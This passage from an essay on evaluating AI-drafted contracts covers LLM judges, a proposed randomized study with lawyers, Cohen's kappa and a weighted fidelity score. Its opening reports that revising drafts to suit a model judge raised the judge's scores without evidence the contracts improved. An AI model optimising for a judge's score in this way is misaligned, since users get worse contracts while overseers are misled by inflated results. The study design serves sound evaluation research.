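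Koike-Akino and colleagues also gave the judge's comments to a drafting model and had it revise its work. After four rounds, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. The attorney's results give little reason to assume that the claims improved, so a company that tuned a contract-drafting tool this way could raise its scores without helping its users.

A judge that does well at one legal task may not be the best for another. Shi and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human experts and chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which came closest to the experts on two kinds of task but not on document drafting. Narrow questions probably help, since BenGER's judge agreed best with people on clearly structured criteria. "Who owns the logo if the client stops after two payments?" is a better question for a judge than "How good is this contract?", and lawyers can check the answer.

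### A study with real users

None of these tests asked people what they wanted from a document of their own. A study that did could begin with one kind of document in one place, such as contracts for small design jobs in California, so that every lawyer would apply the same law. It could run as follows:

1. People who are about to hire a designer write a prompt as they normally would.
2. Before they see a draft, an interviewer takes them through a standard list of situations. For each one, they say which outcomes they would accept, how likely the situation is and what a bad outcome would cost them.
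3. A model drafts the contract from the prompt alone.
4. The researchers randomly assign each person to one way of checking the draft: reading it alone, back-translation, scenario tests or an hour with a lawyer. The person can then ask for changes.
5. Other lawyers decide what the final contract requires in each situation, without seeing the user's answers or knowing how she checked it.
6. The researchers compare the two sets of outcomes and report F, the expected loss, the worst loss and the time each method took. They also count how often a method led someone to change a clause that was already right.

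Each person has to write her prompt before the interview, because if she has just discussed early termination, she will probably mention it. The interview could still make her check the draft more carefully than usual. To measure this effect, the researchers could interview some people only after they had checked their drafts, and compare the two groups' final contracts.

A method that uses scenario tests will look better than it is if the same situations later determine its score. The researchers should therefore keep some situations for scoring only. For example, the scenario tests might cover early termination and late delivery, while the score depends on rejected sketches and the sale of the café.

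The lawyers' time for such a study would cost about $276,000. Suppose 40 percent of people who only read their drafts end up with a serious departure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 25 percent, the study would need about 150 people per method, or 600 in all. With eight scored situations per contract and two lawyers for each, that makes 9,600 readings. At five minutes each, they would take 800 hours, billed at the $345 hourly rate mentioned earlier. A model judge could answer the same questions alongside the lawyers, so that researchers would know which kinds of clause it can be trusted to read in later studies.

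### When the interview changes the answer

A critic could object that the interview creates the intent it is supposed to record, as the earlier question about the designer's portfolio might.

The interviewer can avoid part of the problem by recording every outcome the user would accept instead of a single preferred answer. Even if the café owner hasn't settled on an alternative, she wouldn't accept paying $8,000 for nothing, so the draft still fails in that situation. The interviewer can also ask some questions twice, in different words and on different days, to see which answers stay the same.

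If an answer keeps changing, the researchers can treat it as unsettled and leave that situation out of both sums in the formula. They should report how much weight they removed, because leaving out failures raises the score. If they treated the owner's decision to stop as unsettled, F would rise from 0.80 to 0.80 ÷ 0.85 = 0.94 without any change to the contract.

People also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning a price. Liu's test includes users who tighten their limits partway through a negotiation, and 13 percent of the agreements that followed such a change met only the old limit. In a contract study, the interviewer should repeat the questions just before the person signs. By then the draft may have influenced her, so the researchers should score the contract against both sets of answers and report any difference.

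### When lawyers disagree about the outcome

The lawyers in step 5 will sometimes disagree. For *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, two experts judged whether each clause in a small sample was legally void, and agreed 76 percent of the time. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French law judged whether passages from court decisions applied a particular article of law without citing it. They agreed 66.6 percent of the time.

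Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the French study kappa was 0.33, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about half the time. In TerminalWorld, pairs of checkers agreed on 93 to 95 percent of tasks, but a related measure for three raters was only 0.67, because nearly all tasks were faithful and the checkers would often have agreed by chance. A contract study would have the same problem if most drafts gave the right outcome in most situations.

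Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently people identified issues in contracts. Senior lawyers were the least consistent, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while staff at outsourced legal services scored 1, perhaps because they followed the same checklist.

In AGB-DE's trial, every disagreement was about how to interpret a law or court ruling, not what the clause itself meant. That is encouraging for a study mainly about what a contract's text requires, although the text can also be unclear, as with "all fees". The two experts agreed on how to interpret the vague laws before continuing, which makes the ratings more consistent but also hides doubts that a user might want to know about.

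Several lawyers working independently are a better check than one confident lawyer. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) asked judges and members of the public about insurance disputes that had divided courts, such as whether an injury from sandblasting equipment was caused by "pollution". People in both groups disagreed with one another and overestimated how many others shared their reading.

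The score can keep this disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. Let q(s) be the share of lawyers who think the draft gives the user an outcome she accepts. Then:

F = (sum of w(s) × q(s)) ÷ (sum of all w(s))

If one lawyer in four thinks "all fees" means only the fees due when the job ends, F for the café contract rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the expected loss falls to $1,200. The worst loss is still $8,000. The share of lawyers who accept a reading is only a rough guide to what a court would do, and two lawyers are too few to estimate that share, so the study should bring in several more whenever the first two disagree.

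Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts settle such disputes by surveying the public and adopting the meaning most people choose. Until courts do so, a survey measures how ordinary readers understand a clause, which may differ from its legal effect. It could still help someone choose between two wordings before signing. If 19 of 20 readers thought the café owner kept the logo under the repaired clause, and only 5 of 20 thought so under the original, she would have a good reason to use the repaired one, whichever reading of "all fees" the lawyers preferred.
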